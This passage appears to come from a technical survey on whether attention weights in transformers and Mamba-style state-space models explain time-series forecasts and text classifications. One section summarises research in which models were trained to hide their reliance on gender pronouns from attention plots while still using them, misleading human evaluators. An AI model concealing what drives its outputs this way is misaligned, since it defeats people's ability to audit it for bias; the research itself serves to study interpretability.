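where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the hours at the two steps. It is highest when the hours agree, which happens at lags 24, 48, 72 and so on. The layer produces this pattern without any information about position.

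Lim and colleagues' results point to this explanation. Their model also assigns a softmax weight to each input variable. For past electricity data, the median weight was 0.46 on the hour of day and 0.36 on past electricity use. For traffic, it was 0.30 on the hour and 0.47 on past traffic. When they replaced the LSTM with a standard positional encoding, the error of the median forecast fell for electricity, but for traffic the LSTM was critical. They suggest that direct attention to previous days helps the model learn the daily cycle in electricity use. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the inputs also include a count of the steps since the series began, which lets the model learn position as if it were content.

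Periodic weights can also come from repeating inputs other than a clock, such as the weather. *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (Akamatsu and Yamanaka, 2026) studied a model that forecasts a day of electricity demand in Panama. The model's query summarises the past 168 hours of demand, and its keys describe the weather and holidays for each of the 24 hours to be forecast. The weights therefore cover future hours rather than past lags, but they had a smooth daily shape that was similar from one day to the next. When Akamatsu and Yamanaka replaced the weather inputs with their training-set averages, the weights became nearly uniform. The remaining inputs describe holidays and school days, so the daily shape must have come mostly from the weather.

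Past demand can also produce repeating matches. If a key encodes only the level of demand, a query from the evening peak will match yesterday's evening peak at lag 24 and this morning's peak at a lag of about 10. Extra weight near lag 10 would therefore suggest that the model is matching by content.

If a model takes clock time as an input, one could test directly whether the peaks in its weights come from the hour labels or from position. Shifting the hour labels of all past steps by six hours, while leaving the readings in place, would move the peaks that come from the labels by six hours. Peaks that come from position would stay where they are.

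### Rotary encoding

Many language models use rotary encoding to make attention scores depend on position. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It then rotates each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position before the dot product.

The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If one step turns an arrow by $\theta$, the query at step $i$ has turned by $i\theta$ and the key at step $j$ by $j\theta$. The angle between them has changed by $(i-j)\theta$, which depends only on the lag. Adding up the planes gives

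$$\text{score}_{i,j} = \sum_{d} A_d \cos\big(\theta_d\,(i-j) + \varphi_d\big)$$

*Kairos* (2025), which describes a general-purpose forecasting model, includes a theorem that the amplitude $A_d$ and phase $\varphi_d$ depend only on the content of the two steps. So rotary encoding supplies a set of cosines, and the content sets how strongly each one counts.

Suppose a head's score is $3\cos(2\pi \cdot \text{lag}/24)$. The score is 3 at lag 24 and −3 at lag 12, so after the softmax lag 24 has $e^6$, or about 400, times the weight of lag 12. Lag 24 still gets only 2.5% of the total weight in a 168-hour window, because every other multiple of 24 gets the same weight and nearby lags get almost as much. Lag 23, for example, gets 90% of the weight of lag 24. To single out one lag, a head has to combine cosines with different periods.

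The available periods come from a fixed list. In the usual schedule, which *Mamba-3* also gives, a head with 64 entries has 32 planes, numbered from 0 to 31. Plane $d$ turns by $10000^{-2d/64}$ radians per step. The shortest period is 6.3 steps, and each period after that is a third longer than the one before. The two nearest to 24 steps are 19.9 and 26.5.

Content can shift the phase so that the plane with a period of 26.5 peaks at lag 24. Its next peak then falls at lag 50.5 instead of 48, and the error grows by 2.5 hours with every cycle. The sixth peak falls at lag 156.5 instead of 144, at roughly the opposite time of day. Several planes together can do better over a short window, but no fixed combination of them repeats exactly every 24 steps.

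How well the list of rotary periods matches the cycles in the data also depends on the sampling interval. *Beyond the Next Port* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the duration of ship voyages in six-hour windows, so a day is 4 steps and a week is 28. On such data, the standard rotary list would have a period close to a week but none as short as a day.

The mismatch matters for recommender systems too, because people's viewing follows daily and weekly routines. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ClockRoPE*, point out that the usual schedule was meant to make attention decay over long distances. They instead derive the frequencies from the periodic pattern they want attention to follow, and report that this improved engagement in live tests on a large video platform. *Rotate Both Ways* (2025) replaces position with clock time, so designers can choose the periods in seconds or days.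 In *Learning to Rotate* (2026), a small network learns the angles from timestamps. All three papers study recommendation, so they don't show how much these methods would help forecasting.

Even a plane with a period of exactly 24 hours applies the same rotation at lag 24 every day. But a demand forecaster should rely on lag 24 less on a Monday than on a Tuesday, since Sunday's demand is a poor guide to Monday's. *T-RoPE* (2026) notes more generally that a rotation depending only on the time difference cannot represent seasonal shifts on its own. The difference between Monday and Tuesday has to come from the content, which changes the amplitudes and phases.

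Rotary encoding also does not guarantee periodic weights. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) argues that language models use the slowest planes to match meaning, because distance hardly affects them. In the 64-entry head, the slowest plane needs about 47,000 steps for one turn, so it turns only 1.3 degrees over a 168-hour window. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and Kozachinskiy (2025) built tasks that depended purely on position or purely on the identity of symbols. They could control a transformer's performance on these tasks by changing which frequencies its heads could access. A forecaster that relied mainly on the slow planes would get no periodic weights from its rotary encoding.

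### Complex-valued states

A state-space layer has no scores to rotate, but it can rotate its state. Each step multiplies the state by a factor. If the factor is a complex number, it shrinks the state by $\rho$ and also turns it by an angle $\omega$. With constant coefficients, the hidden attention weight at lag $x$ is then

$$w(x) = c\,\rho^{\,x} \cos(\omega x + \varphi)$$

which is a cosine that fades with lag. S4, the early state-space model that Morita trained on lists of integers, had complex factors of this kind.

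A layer can match a daily cycle by rotating its state 15 degrees per hour. With $\rho = 0.99$, $c = 1$ and $\varphi = 0$, the weight is −0.89 at a lag of 12 hours, 0.79 at 24 hours and 0.18 at 168 hours. Training can adjust $\omega$, so the period does not have to come from a fixed list.

The layer subtracts the reading from 12 hours ago, so it compares the same hour yesterday with the opposite time of day. A plot of the weights' absolute values, like the ones Ali and colleagues made for Mamba, would peak every 12 hours and wrongly suggest a half-day rhythm.

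### Why Mamba's decay factors cannot keep a rhythm

Mamba replaced the complex factors with real numbers between 0 and 1. Each state then only fades, and with constant parameters the weight at lag $x$ is a sum of $N$ exponentials, one per state:

$$w(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{N} c_m\, e^{-\lambda_m x}, \qquad \lambda_m > 0$$

The coefficients $c_m$ can have either sign, so the sum can cross zero, but at most $N-1$ times unless it is zero everywhere.

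The proof is by induction on the number of states $N$. A single exponential never crosses zero. For a larger sum, multiplying $w(x)$ by $e^{\lambda_1 x}$ keeps its zeros in place and turns the first term into a constant. That constant disappears from the slope of the new curve, leaving a sum of $N-1$ exponentials, which has at most $N-2$ zeros by the previous step. A smooth curve levels off between each pair of neighboring zeros, so $w(x)$ has at most one more zero than the slope, or $N-1$ in total.

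The same limit applies to bumps in weights that never become negative. The slope of $w(x)$ is a sum of the same $N$ exponentials, so the curve has at most $N-1$ peaks and troughs in total. After the last one, it moves steadily towards zero.

The limit still allows 15 states to match the 14 sign changes that a daily cosine makes in a week. However, to make the swings similar in size, the layer would need large positive and negative coefficients that almost cancel, and the rhythm would still stop after the fourteenth sign change. Two complex-valued states, or one rotating pair of real numbers, can continue the rhythm indefinitely.

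A lasting rhythm in Mamba's weights must therefore come from the quantities that depend on the input. For example, the step size could change with the time of day. Suppose a single state with $A = -1$ and $B = C = 1$ has a step size of 0.1 at 6 pm and 0.01 at every other hour. For an output at 6 pm, the reading 24 hours earlier has a weight of 0.072 and the reading 12 hours earlier has a weight of 0.008, so the model appears to emphasize lag 24. A later section examines a Mamba solar forecaster with a reported 24-hour pattern.

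For an output at midnight, though, the reading 24 hours earlier has a weight of only 0.007. The largest weight, 0.094, is at lag 6, which is again the 6 pm reading. This layer therefore favours a time of day rather than a fixed lag. This preference appears as vertical stripes in a plot of the hidden attention matrix, with one stripe for each 6 pm input.

The write and read vectors can make the weights depend on the lag itself. If $B_j$ and $C_i$ both encode the hour, their dot product is highest when the hours agree, just as with attention keys and queries. The stripes then run parallel to the diagonal. Averaging over outputs at every hour of the day blurs the vertical stripes and preserves the diagonal ones. If every forecast starts at midnight and someone plots only the first output, the two patterns look the same.

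### What Mamba-3 restores

*Mamba-3* brings complex factors back, but with an angle that depends on the input. For one rotating pair of states, and leaving aside the extra term from its trapezoidal rule, the hidden attention weight has the form

$$\tilde{\alpha}_{i,j} = r_{i,j}\; a_{j+1} \cdots a_i \; \cos\big(\theta_{j+1} + \cdots + \theta_i + \varphi_{i,j}\big)$$

Here $a_k$ is the fade factor and $\theta_k$ the rotation angle at step $k$, while $r_{i,j}$ and $\varphi_{i,j}$ depend on what step $j$ wrote and step $i$ read. The paper proves that this is equivalent to a Mamba-2 layer with rotary encoding applied to $B$ and $C$, except that the angles depend on the inputs.

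If every step rotated the state by 15 degrees, the weights would repeat every 24 steps. But the angle could also vary with the data, so that a full rotation takes 20 steps in one stretch and 30 in another. The weights averaged over many windows could then look smooth even if they were periodic in every window.

Mamba-3 includes rotation for counting rather than for modeling seasonal patterns. The main example is parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A state can solve this by making a half turn at every 1 and staying still at every 0. Mamba-3 reached a scaled accuracy of 100% on this task, compared with 2.27% without rotation and 1.56% with standard rotary encoding.

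Liang and Song (2026), in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, asked whether the oscillation itself was responsible. They describe Mamba-3's rotating pair of states as an underdamped system, which swings back and forth as it settles, like a pendulum in air. As controls, they built overdamped and critically damped versions, which link the two states in a similar way but settle without oscillating. The table gives their scaled accuracies in percent.

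| Model | Parity | Mod 3 | Arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3, turn depends on input | 100.0 | 95.26 | 95.68 |
| Mamba-3, fixed turn | 4.05 | 0.85 | 25.49 |
| Mamba-3, no rotation | 3.03 | 0.78 | 48.95 |
| Overdamped | 3.27 | 0.58 | 81.60 |
| Critically damped | 3.22 | 0.32 | 1.97 |
| Mamba-2 | 3.91 | 0.04 | 36.76 |

Only the version with an input-dependent rotation succeeds on parity and Mod 3. The arithmetic results are less clear because the overdamped version also does well, and because the score without rotation was 1.49% in the original Mamba-3 experiments but 48.95% here.

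Rotating by a fixed angle at each step would make the weights vary periodically with lag, but it fails on all three tasks. Mamba-3's rotation helps on these tasks because its angle depends on the input, so a periodic pattern in its weights may reflect counting.

Liang and Song suggest that rotation also helps language models by keeping successive inputs from piling up in the state. When they set the rotation to zero in groups of neighbouring layers in trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy fell substantially on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a word from the preceding passage, but changed only modestly on factual recall. New inputs also pointed more in the same direction as the existing state, and the state grew larger.

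*Mamba-3* notes that older complex-valued models did well on audio and images, where frequencies carry information, but that complex numbers generally did not help with language. Electricity demand also has obvious frequencies, so a forecaster might well learn a turn of 15 degrees per hour, but neither paper tests forecasting.

### Architectures with a built-in period

Some forecasting models build periodicity into their architecture instead of relying on training to produce it. Autoformer, a transformer from 2021, replaced the comparison of single time steps with autocorrelation, which measures the similarity between a series and a shifted copy of itself. It then combined similar stretches of the series from different periods.

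*PHAT* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to data whose variables can have different periods. The model applies a Fourier transform to each variable and keeps the strongest frequencies. For example, a frequency of seven cycles per 168-hour window gives a period of 24 hours. The model then groups variables that share a period and folds each one into a grid. For a 24-hour period, the grid has one row per hour of the day and one column per day.

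Attention then works along the rows and columns of this grid. One part links the same hour on different days, and the other links different hours of the same day. The second part applies a penalty that grows with distance around the clock, so 11 pm and 1 am count as two hours apart. It also subtracts one set of softmax weights from another, which lets it represent hours whose demand moves in opposite directions.

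Ma and colleagues report that their model had the best result on 71 of 96 measures, across 14 data sets and against 18 other models. This is good evidence that a built-in period helps accuracy, but the weights are little evidence of what the model learned, because links between the same hour on different days can only fall on multiples of the period. Before folding, a linear layer also converts the look-back window into a sequence as long as the forecast, so each position in the grid can mix readings from the whole window. A large weight between positions 24 steps apart is therefore not a weight on the reading from 24 hours ago.

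Shen and colleagues' small forecasting model uses past readings more directly, predicting each hour of a future day as a weighted sum of the same hour on past days. Because the period is set to 24 hours in advance, the weights would fall at lags of whole days even if the training data were random noise.

### A periodic series does not require a long lag

Suppose demand follows a perfect sine wave with a period of 24 hours. Its correlation with itself at lag 24 is exactly 1. But the two latest readings are enough to predict the next one:

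$$x_t = 2\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi}{24}\Big)\, x_{t-1} - x_{t-2} \approx 1.93\, x_{t-1} - x_{t-2}$$

One forecaster could copy the reading from lag 24 and another could use only lags 1 and 2, and both would always be right. We cannot tell from the series' autocorrelation which method a forecaster uses. If the daily shape is more complicated, a sum of several sine waves, a forecaster using only recent readings needs two for each wave and one more for the average level.

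Noise makes the long lags more useful. If each reading has an independent measurement error, the formula with two lags passes on 4.7 times the error variance of a single reading. Copying lag 24 passes it on unchanged, and averaging the same hour over seven days cuts it to a seventh. Forecasters trained on noisy data should therefore gain from looking back whole days, though not necessarily from lag 24 in particular. If demand was 900 megawatts at lag 24 and 905 at lag 48, moving 0.3 of the weight from one to the other changes their weighted sum by only 1.5 megawatts. Either split would give a similar training loss, so the heights of the daily peaks may be partly arbitrary.

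Past days may be even less necessary when a model receives the time as an input. Lim and colleagues' electricity model gave the hour of day a median weight of 0.74 among the known inputs for the forecast hours. It could learn much of the average daily cycle from that input alone. The skip connection around its attention block would let this information reach the forecast even if the attention weights still had daily spikes.

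Lim and colleagues tested how much the attention layer matters by replacing its computed weights with a fixed matrix learned in training. This was among the most damaging changes they tried. But a fixed matrix can also contain daily spikes, so the experiment measures the benefit of adapting the weights to each window and gives little evidence about the spikes.

Akamatsu and Yamanaka tested whether the hour with the most attention explains when their model expects demand to peak. Over 31 days in January 2019, the forecast peak had a median error of 0 hours and was exactly right on 51.6% of days. The hour with the largest weight had a median error of 5 hours and was never right. The hours within one hour of the actual peak received only 1.16 times the weight they would have had under uniform attention.

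In two further training runs from different random starts, the median error of the most-attended hour was 6 hours and 1 hour, so the size of this error depends heavily on chance. In every run, the forecast was closer to the true peak than the most-attended hour was on most days. One query serves all 24 forecast hours and the keys contain no demand, so there was no strong reason for attention and demand to peak at the same hour. But the weights were smooth, stable from day to day and responsive to the weather, so someone who saw only the plot could easily have believed the explanation.

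Days that break the routine can separate some of these possibilities. On the day after a public holiday, the reading at lag 24 is a poor predictor, although its position and hour label are unchanged. If its weight stays the same as on other days, position or the hour label probably sets it. If the weight drops, the layer is also responding to the kind of day.

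## Does a large weight show that the model used the input?

Akamatsu and Yamanaka's demand forecaster is one case in which attention weights fail to explain a prediction. Since 2019, researchers working on language have argued about whether attention weights can explain predictions at all. They have mostly tested whether the weights agree with the measured influence of the inputs, and how changing the weights affects the output.

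Most of these tests used a simpler model than a transformer. An LSTM reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word, a single attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors, and a small classifier turns the average into a prediction. There is only one set of attention weights, so this should be a favourable case for interpreting attention as an explanation.

### Weak agreement with measured influence

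Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such models to classify reviews, news and hospital notes, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each test text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

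The average τ between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the data set and class. The average τ between attention weights and deletion ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Two rankings with a τ of 0.4 order 70% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance.

One objection is that most words in a text hardly matter, so their ranking by importance is noise and lowers τ. Jain and Wallace concede this, but reply that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and deletion. Those two measures agreed with each other more than with attention, by 0.2 or more on average. Attention may still identify the few most important words correctly and rank the rest badly.

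The LSTM seems to cause much of the mismatch. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with a layer that processes each word separately, the average τ with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Part of that rise comes from the method. They held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, so in the simple model each word's gradient is its attention weight times another factor. But agreement with the effects of deleting words, which are not tied to the weights in this way, also rose by about 0.375 on average.

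Each attention weight in the LSTM model applies to a vector that already contains information from the surrounding words, but the plot labels the weight with a single word. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found that attention correlates better with the importance of these intermediate vectors than with the importance of the input words. The weights may therefore describe the attention layer fairly well but still mislead someone who reads them as weights on words.

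### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while keeping everything else in the trained model fixed. In one negative film review, the model gave a large weight to "waste" and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, and the median change in the prediction was 0.006.

They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by at most 0.01. The weights they found often differed from the originals by nearly as much as their measure allows. For this review, the search found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste". They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

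Diabetes was an exception, in that changing the weights usually changed the prediction when the model predicted from hospital notes that a patient had the disease. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those notes are decisive. In most other texts, the LSTM may spread the evidence so widely that almost any average of its vectors gives the same answer. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), reports a similar explanation from a later study, which found that all the input tokens had roughly the same influence on the prediction.

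Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the argument from swapped weights. A trained model computes its attention weights using parameters learned together with the rest of the network, whereas the swapped weights are inserted by hand for each text and no model produced them. They add that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so finding an alternative does not make the original false. Alternatives are also easy to find in a two-class task such as classifying film reviews, because the model reduces a typical review of about 179 words to a single number.

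### Baselines for the dispute

To compare attention weights, we need to know how much they matter for the task and how much they vary by chance. To test the first, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained LSTM models in which every word always had the same weight. This lowered the F1 score (1 is perfect) by less than 0.01 on two news tasks. They dropped those tasks because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

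They also trained the same model from eight random starting points. The weights changed little between runs for short film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes it less surprising that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for those patients. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also found highly unstable attention on the diabetes notes. Each run's weights could still be faithful to that run's model, but a plot from a single run would be poor evidence about which words matter for diagnosing diabetes.

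Wiegreffe and Pinter addressed their own objection about inserted weights by training complete models to match the original predictions with different attention weights. They found models that did this on all four remaining tasks with no real loss in F1, although the weights differed less than those from Jain and Wallace's search. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method did not produce different weights for question answering or sentence-pair inference, so the result may not extend far beyond classification.

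Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the alternative weights were as useful as the originals. They took a simple model that processes each word separately and made it average the words using weights from another model. The table gives F1 scores.

| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, original LSTM's weights | Simple model, alternative weights |
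|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews, single sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews, full length | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model on every task, while the alternative weights were much worse on three of the four. Ordinary attention weights therefore tend to be larger on words that carry information about the answer.

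But that result is about the words, and the dispute was about how the model reached its prediction. On both film-review tasks, the model that supplied the alternative weights was about as accurate as the original. Although its weights were poor guides to the informative words, it still extracted the information it needed, presumably through the LSTM. The diabetes comparison is weaker because that model's F1 had already fallen to 0.690 at the setting used for this test. The experiment supports reading attention as a clue to which inputs are informative, but it does not show whether the model relied on those inputs in proportion to their weights.

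### Removing the heaviest positions

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether a weight reflects the importance of the vector it multiplies, not how that vector relates to words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the classifier again. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted a review's rating, with five or ten possible labels.

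Removing the vector with the largest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. But the difference between the two effects was often tiny, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In most cases, removing the top vector did not change the model's decision. This surprised Serrano and Smith, because some of their models attended to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer of them.

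They next removed vectors one at a time, starting with the most heavily weighted, until the decision changed. If the weights ranked importance correctly, this should take few removals. They compared this order with a random one and with an order based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. The attention order usually needed fewer removals than the random order, but the gradient order often needed fewer still. In every model with an encoder (a layer that mixes information between words before attention), the gradient order beat the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it lost to it.

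A model may have used the removed vector even if its decision does not change. Suppose a question contains two sentences about football, and either is enough for the model to choose "Sports". Removing one leaves the answer unchanged, although the model may have used both. Serrano and Smith mention such redundancy as a partial explanation, but it does not explain the gradient order's advantage, because both orders were tested on the same redundant texts.

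The encoder affected how many removals it took to change a decision here too. It took fewer when each vector drew only on the two words to either side, and fewer still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked importance about as well as gradients did, or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for words processed separately, although the two teams measured importance differently.

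### Models that hide what they use

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can be trained to give almost no weight to an input it depends on. One task was to label biographies as male or female, where the correct label depended entirely on the pronouns. BERT normally gave the pronouns about 81% of the relevant attention, averaged over heads, and was right every time. After training to keep this weight low, it gave them less than 0.001% and was still right 99.9% of the time. Without the pronouns, accuracy was 72.8%.

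Information from the pronouns still reached the answer. In an LSTM model, it spread to neighbouring vectors before the attention layer, so more than 99% of answers remained correct when the pronouns' weights were afterwards set to zero. In a model where information couldn't spread this way, the pronouns' vectors grew longer, which compensated for their small weights. The same can happen in a forecaster if its layers mix time steps or if some readings produce large value vectors.

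Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether such weights mislead people. They showed three graduate students the predictions of a model that used gender to guess whether someone was a physician or a surgeon. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original weights highlighted and 0% when they saw the altered weights, although the model still relied on gender. They rated the altered explanations almost as trustworthy as the originals, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale.

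The experiment shows that a small attention weight does not prove that a model ignored an input. This matters most when the person presenting the attention plot also trained the model and has a reason to want it to look fair. The experiment does not show that ordinary training hides important inputs this thoroughly, because these models' training explicitly rewarded hiding them.

### When different weights give exactly the same output

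In the studies so far, changing the weights usually moved the prediction a little. For long enough inputs, some changes to the weights leave the output unchanged. For example, if a head attends to three time steps whose values are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2, it outputs 1 whether it puts all its weight on the second step or splits the weight equally between the first and third.

| Weights on steps 1, 2 and 3 | Output |
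|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.60 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 = 1 |
| 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 0.10 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1 |

The first set of weights peaks in the middle and the second is U-shaped, but this head passes the same output to later layers in both cases. Any weights of the form $(0.2+t,\ 0.6-2t,\ 0.2+t)$ give that output, as long as all three stay positive. If there were only two steps, with values 0 and 1, the output would equal the weight on the second step, so only one set of weights could produce it.

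Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Let $V$ be the matrix with one value vector per row, $a$ the row of attention weights and $\tilde a$ a change to them. The output stays the same and the weights still sum to one if

$$\tilde a\, V = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \tilde a_j = 0$$

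For $n$ steps and value vectors with $d_v$ entries, requiring the weights to sum to one and produce the same output gives $d_v + 1$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns. If $n$ is larger than $d_v + 1$, these equations have infinitely many solutions. Softmax weights are always positive, so they stay positive under a small enough change toward another solution. With 64-entry value vectors, the weights over a 168-hour window can vary in at least 103 independent directions without affecting the head's output.

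Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In the three-step example, it is (0, 0.2, 0.4) for both sets of weights. These numbers no longer sum to one, and in other cases some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

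BERT's raw and effective attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and they became less correlated as texts grew longer. In the middle layers, raw attention peaked on the separator token. This peak was absent from effective attention, which fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the token passes on little information.

Effective attention is limited as an explanation because it depends only on the output and the value vectors, so it can't show which of the possible weightings the head computed. In the example, step 1 gets zero effective attention because its value vector is zero, whatever weight the query and key gave it.

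In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object that the proof ignores how a head computes its weights. A head must produce its matrix of scores from short query and key vectors, so the matrix's rank cannot exceed the length of a key vector. They constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each of a set of film reviews between 66 and 128 tokens long, and a head with 64-entry keys could not have produced any of them. Weights are therefore closer to unique than the proof implied, but not always unique.

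This objection is weaker for forecasters in which a layer computes the forecast from a single query. The matrix then has only one row, and a rank limit, which constrains all rows together, excludes nothing on its own.

Non-uniqueness also has limited consequences for a particular prediction, because the model computed one definite set of weights that anyone can read off. However, two models could agree on every output while one has a peak at lag 24 and the other a peak at lag 48.

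### Tests beyond recurrent classifiers

Much of this evidence comes from recurrent networks. The transformers in the studies that Bibal and colleagues surveyed are early ones, far smaller than current language models. They are mainly BERT and its relatives, with one study each of GPT-2 and XLNet. The survey also notes that few studies in the debate deal with several attention heads at once.

In their survey, Bibal and colleagues describe studies in which some heads of BERT followed grammatical relations, such as the link from a verb to its object, and some heads of GPT-2 attended to specific parts of speech. The survey counts these findings as global explanations, which describe what a head does across many texts but do not establish why the model gave a particular answer. It also cites a theoretical result that attention weights are not Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates.

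The position profiles that Herasimchyk and colleagues predicted were also averages over many texts. Such averages can be informative even when one head's weights on one text are not.

Whether a large weight shows that the model used the input depends on the task as well as the architecture. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that altering the weights harmed performance much more when a model compared two texts or generated a new one than when it classified a single text. According to Bibal and colleagues' summary, this is because attention over a single input sequence acts like a gate that scales each vector, so its weights do not explain the model's reasoning.

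A model can need attention to translate well without its weights having to line up with the words a reader would expect. Pruthi and colleagues scored English-to-German translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. A recurrent model scored 24.4 with learned attention, 18.5 with equal weights and 14.9 with no attention. When they trained the model to avoid attending to the matching English words, the share of attention on those words fell from 20.6% to 7.0%, but the score fell only to 23.7.

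### Can forecasters do without attention?

Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights is especially relevant to time series, where simple linear models often forecast as well as transformers. In *Why Attention Fails*, Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025) applied similar tests to two forecasting transformers, PatchTST and iTransformer. PatchTST cuts a series into stretches called patches and treats each one as a token. iTransformer treats each variable's whole history as a token, so its attention weights apply to variables rather than lags.

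They replaced the attention matrix in four ways:

| Replacement | What remains |
|---|---|
| All zeros | Each token keeps only its own content, through the residual path |
| Identity matrix | Each token attends only to itself |
| Equal weights | Tokens mix, but without regard to content |
| Fixed matrix learned in training | Tokens mix in the same way for every input |

Forecast error stayed about the same on most data sets and fell on some. Liang and colleagues conclude that these transformers often degenerate into multilayer perceptrons, which are simple feed-forward networks without attention.

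Because retraining might let the other layers take over attention's work, Liang and colleagues also disturbed already trained models by adding noise to the attention scores and blending the weights with a uniform average. The error hardly changed, whereas similar disturbances to the feed-forward layers increased it sharply. Lengthening PatchTST's patches until the whole input was a single token, which leaves attention with no other tokens to compare, also made little difference.

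PatchTST can still combine information from different times because its last step joins all the tokens into one vector and applies a linear layer. That layer has separate weights for each patch position, much like a forecaster with a fixed weight for each lag. When Liang and colleagues removed the positional encoding from a trained PatchTST, its error stayed at 0.142. The same change reduced the accuracy of an image transformer with a similar design from 89.8% to 32.4%. A plot of PatchTST's attention would therefore leave out the layer where much of its weighting of time probably happens.

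They also built an artificial series in which attention should have been useful. It combined a sine wave, noise and regular triangular bumps, with the height of each bump depending on the height of the one before. A good model should find the latest bump and apply the rule. PatchTST did not learn the rule, and in the example they plot, it gave almost no attention to the patch containing the latest bump. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the way the model first converts readings into vectors. If they are right, the model failed to learn useful attention, and a better design might correct this.

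Their own results include some evidence against a complete collapse. On the electricity and traffic data, removing attention entirely made forecasts slightly worse, but replacing its weights with equal or fixed ones did not. Exchanging information between tokens therefore helped a little on those data, but choosing weights according to content did not.

Lim and colleagues' Temporal Fusion Transformer provides stronger counter-evidence, since its forecasts became much worse when its attention matrix was held fixed. One likely reason for the difference is that this model has no final layer that joins the whole window, so it relies more on its LSTM and attention layer to bring past information to each forecast hour. Whether attention can be left out should therefore be tested separately for each forecaster, and an easy way to do this is to train the same model with equal attention weights.

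Attention weights can influence a model's forecasts without making them more accurate. For example, disturbing the weights could raise some forecasts and lower others while leaving the average error unchanged. A test of influence would therefore compare the forecasts themselves before and after the disturbance. If the forecasts barely change, the weights explain little about the model's output. If they change but the average error does not, the weights may still help explain individual forecasts, including bad ones.

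### What "explanation" can mean

Part of the dispute is about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that if an explanation only has to be plausible, a second plausible explanation does not refute it. They agree that if it has to be faithful, meaning that it identifies what was responsible for a prediction, then very different weights with the same prediction are a serious problem. This distinction covers part of the disagreement, but readers can draw several more specific claims from a peak in a plot, such as a weight of 0.3 on lag 24 in a demand forecaster.

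| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| This head multiplied the value vector at lag 24 by 0.3 | The weight alone |
| Engineers find the peak a convincing reason for the forecast | A study with engineers |
| Lag 24 contains useful information about demand | A separate model that forecasts better with these weights than with equal ones |
| Changing the reading at lag 24 would change this forecast | Changing the reading and running the model again |
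| The model could not have made this forecast without lag 24 | Removing lag 24 together with other inputs that carry the same information |
| The model needs attention to forecast accurately | Retraining it with equal or fixed weights |

None of the later claims follows from the first, and a later claim can be true when the first is false. If lags 24 and 48 carry the same information, the forecast may respond to a change at lag 24 even though the model could manage without it. An engineer who wants to know whether a faulty meter reading distorted today's forecast needs to test the fourth claim. Deciding whether the company can stop storing yesterday's readings requires testing the fifth, on many days.

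## How can weights be turned into measures of influence?

Changing a reading and running the model again measures the reading's influence directly, but it is slow. Testing every hour of a 168-hour window takes 168 extra runs, and testing every pair of hours takes another 14,028. Weights are available after a single run, so researchers have looked for ways to correct them. Raw weights don't reflect the size of the values they multiply, the mixing of positions in earlier layers, or how changing an input changes the weights themselves. A head may also give certain positions high weights regardless of what those positions contain.

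### Including the values

Kobayashi and colleagues, who found that BERT's separator token combines large weights with short vectors, proposed norm-based analysis as a correction. It replaces the attention weight $a_{i,j}$ with the length of the vector that position $j$ adds to the head's output at position $i$:

$$\| a_{i,j}\, f(x_j) \|$$

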